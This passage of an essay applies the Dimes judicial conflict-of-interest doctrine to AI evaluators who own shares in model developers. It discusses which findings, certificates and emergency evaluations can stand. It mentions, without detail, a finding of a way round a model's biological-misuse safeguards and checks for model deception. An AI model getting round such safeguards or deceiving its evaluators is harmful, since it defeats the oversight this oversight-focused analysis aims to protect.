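1. A method of getting round the safeguards against biological misuse. The developer should fix this at once, because the finding was against the evaluator's interest and others can easily check it.
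2. A score of seven out of 50 on a hacking test. Readers can keep this as a provisional figure until someone independent repeats the test, preferably with different prompts as well.
3. An opinion that the remaining risk is low. Readers should disregard this, since it is the part that her shares could most easily have influenced.
4. A statement that the evaluator looked for signs of deception and found none. This should also go, because nobody can tell how hard she looked.

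If she had owned shares in a rival, she would have had the opposite interest. The developer could then reasonably demand an independent check of her damaging findings, and her reassuring ones would deserve more trust. An evaluator such as Gray Swan can gain from both favourable and alarming reports, so the direction of its interest may be too uncertain to show which findings need checking.

A certificate needs a different remedy, because other people have relied on the permission it gave. If the developer has not released the model, it should wait for a new certificate. If the model has 100 million users, withdrawing it could disrupt hospitals and businesses when there is no evidence that it is dangerous. In *Dimes*, the order against Dimes remained in force because a judge without shares had made it and the House of Lords confirmed it. The equivalent would be to keep the model in use for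 a short fixed period, say 20 working days, while an independent evaluator repeats the evaluation. The developer should restrict the model sooner if the existing findings already show a serious danger.

Lord Campbell wanted to set aside Cottenham's order partly as a warning to other tribunals. Keeping part of a tainted report weakens that kind of warning, because an evaluator who knows that most of her findings will survive has less reason to disclose her shares. As a penalty, her organisation could instead repay the fee, pay for the new test and publish the conflict wherever the report appeared. Readers would keep the useful findings, and the organisation would still have a strong reason to check its staff's shareholdings beforehand.

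### Could necessity excuse a conflicted expert?

Suppose only one person outside the developers can assess a certain biological danger, and she owns shares in the company whose model needs testing. The necessity exception in *Dimes* would not cover her, because she has rare knowledge but no legal power that others lack. Conflicts like hers are not unusual. According to *Wembley*, an article by the law firm CMS, people with real expertise in technical fields often have a direct or indirect interest in the outcome.

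The law on expert witnesses is a better fit for the evaluator who owns shares. Like Molyneux, she could ask to be heard because there was no alternative, but she could not ask people to trust her as if she had no shares.

Necessity is a weaker excuse for letting a conflicted evaluator certify a model than for letting a conflicted judge hear a case. A court has to decide the dispute before it, because refusing would leave one side without justice, whereas a developer can postpone a launch. The delay may cost the developer a great deal of money and make people who would benefit from the model wait, but it also gives the developer a reason to find or train an independent specialist. If a shortage of qualified people automatically allowed a conflicted one to certify, developers would have less reason to help the field grow.

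In an emergency, however, such as when a model already in use starts helping people break into hospital networks, the evaluation should not be delayed for a month to find an evaluator without shares. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly argue that when harm is near and no adequate test exists, whoever can develop one fastest should do so. The conflicted specialist should start work immediately and disclose her shares. If she warns that the model is dangerous, the authorities could restrict it at once, because the restriction is against her interest and can be reversed later. If she says the danger has passed, they should wait for an independent evaluator before accepting her word.
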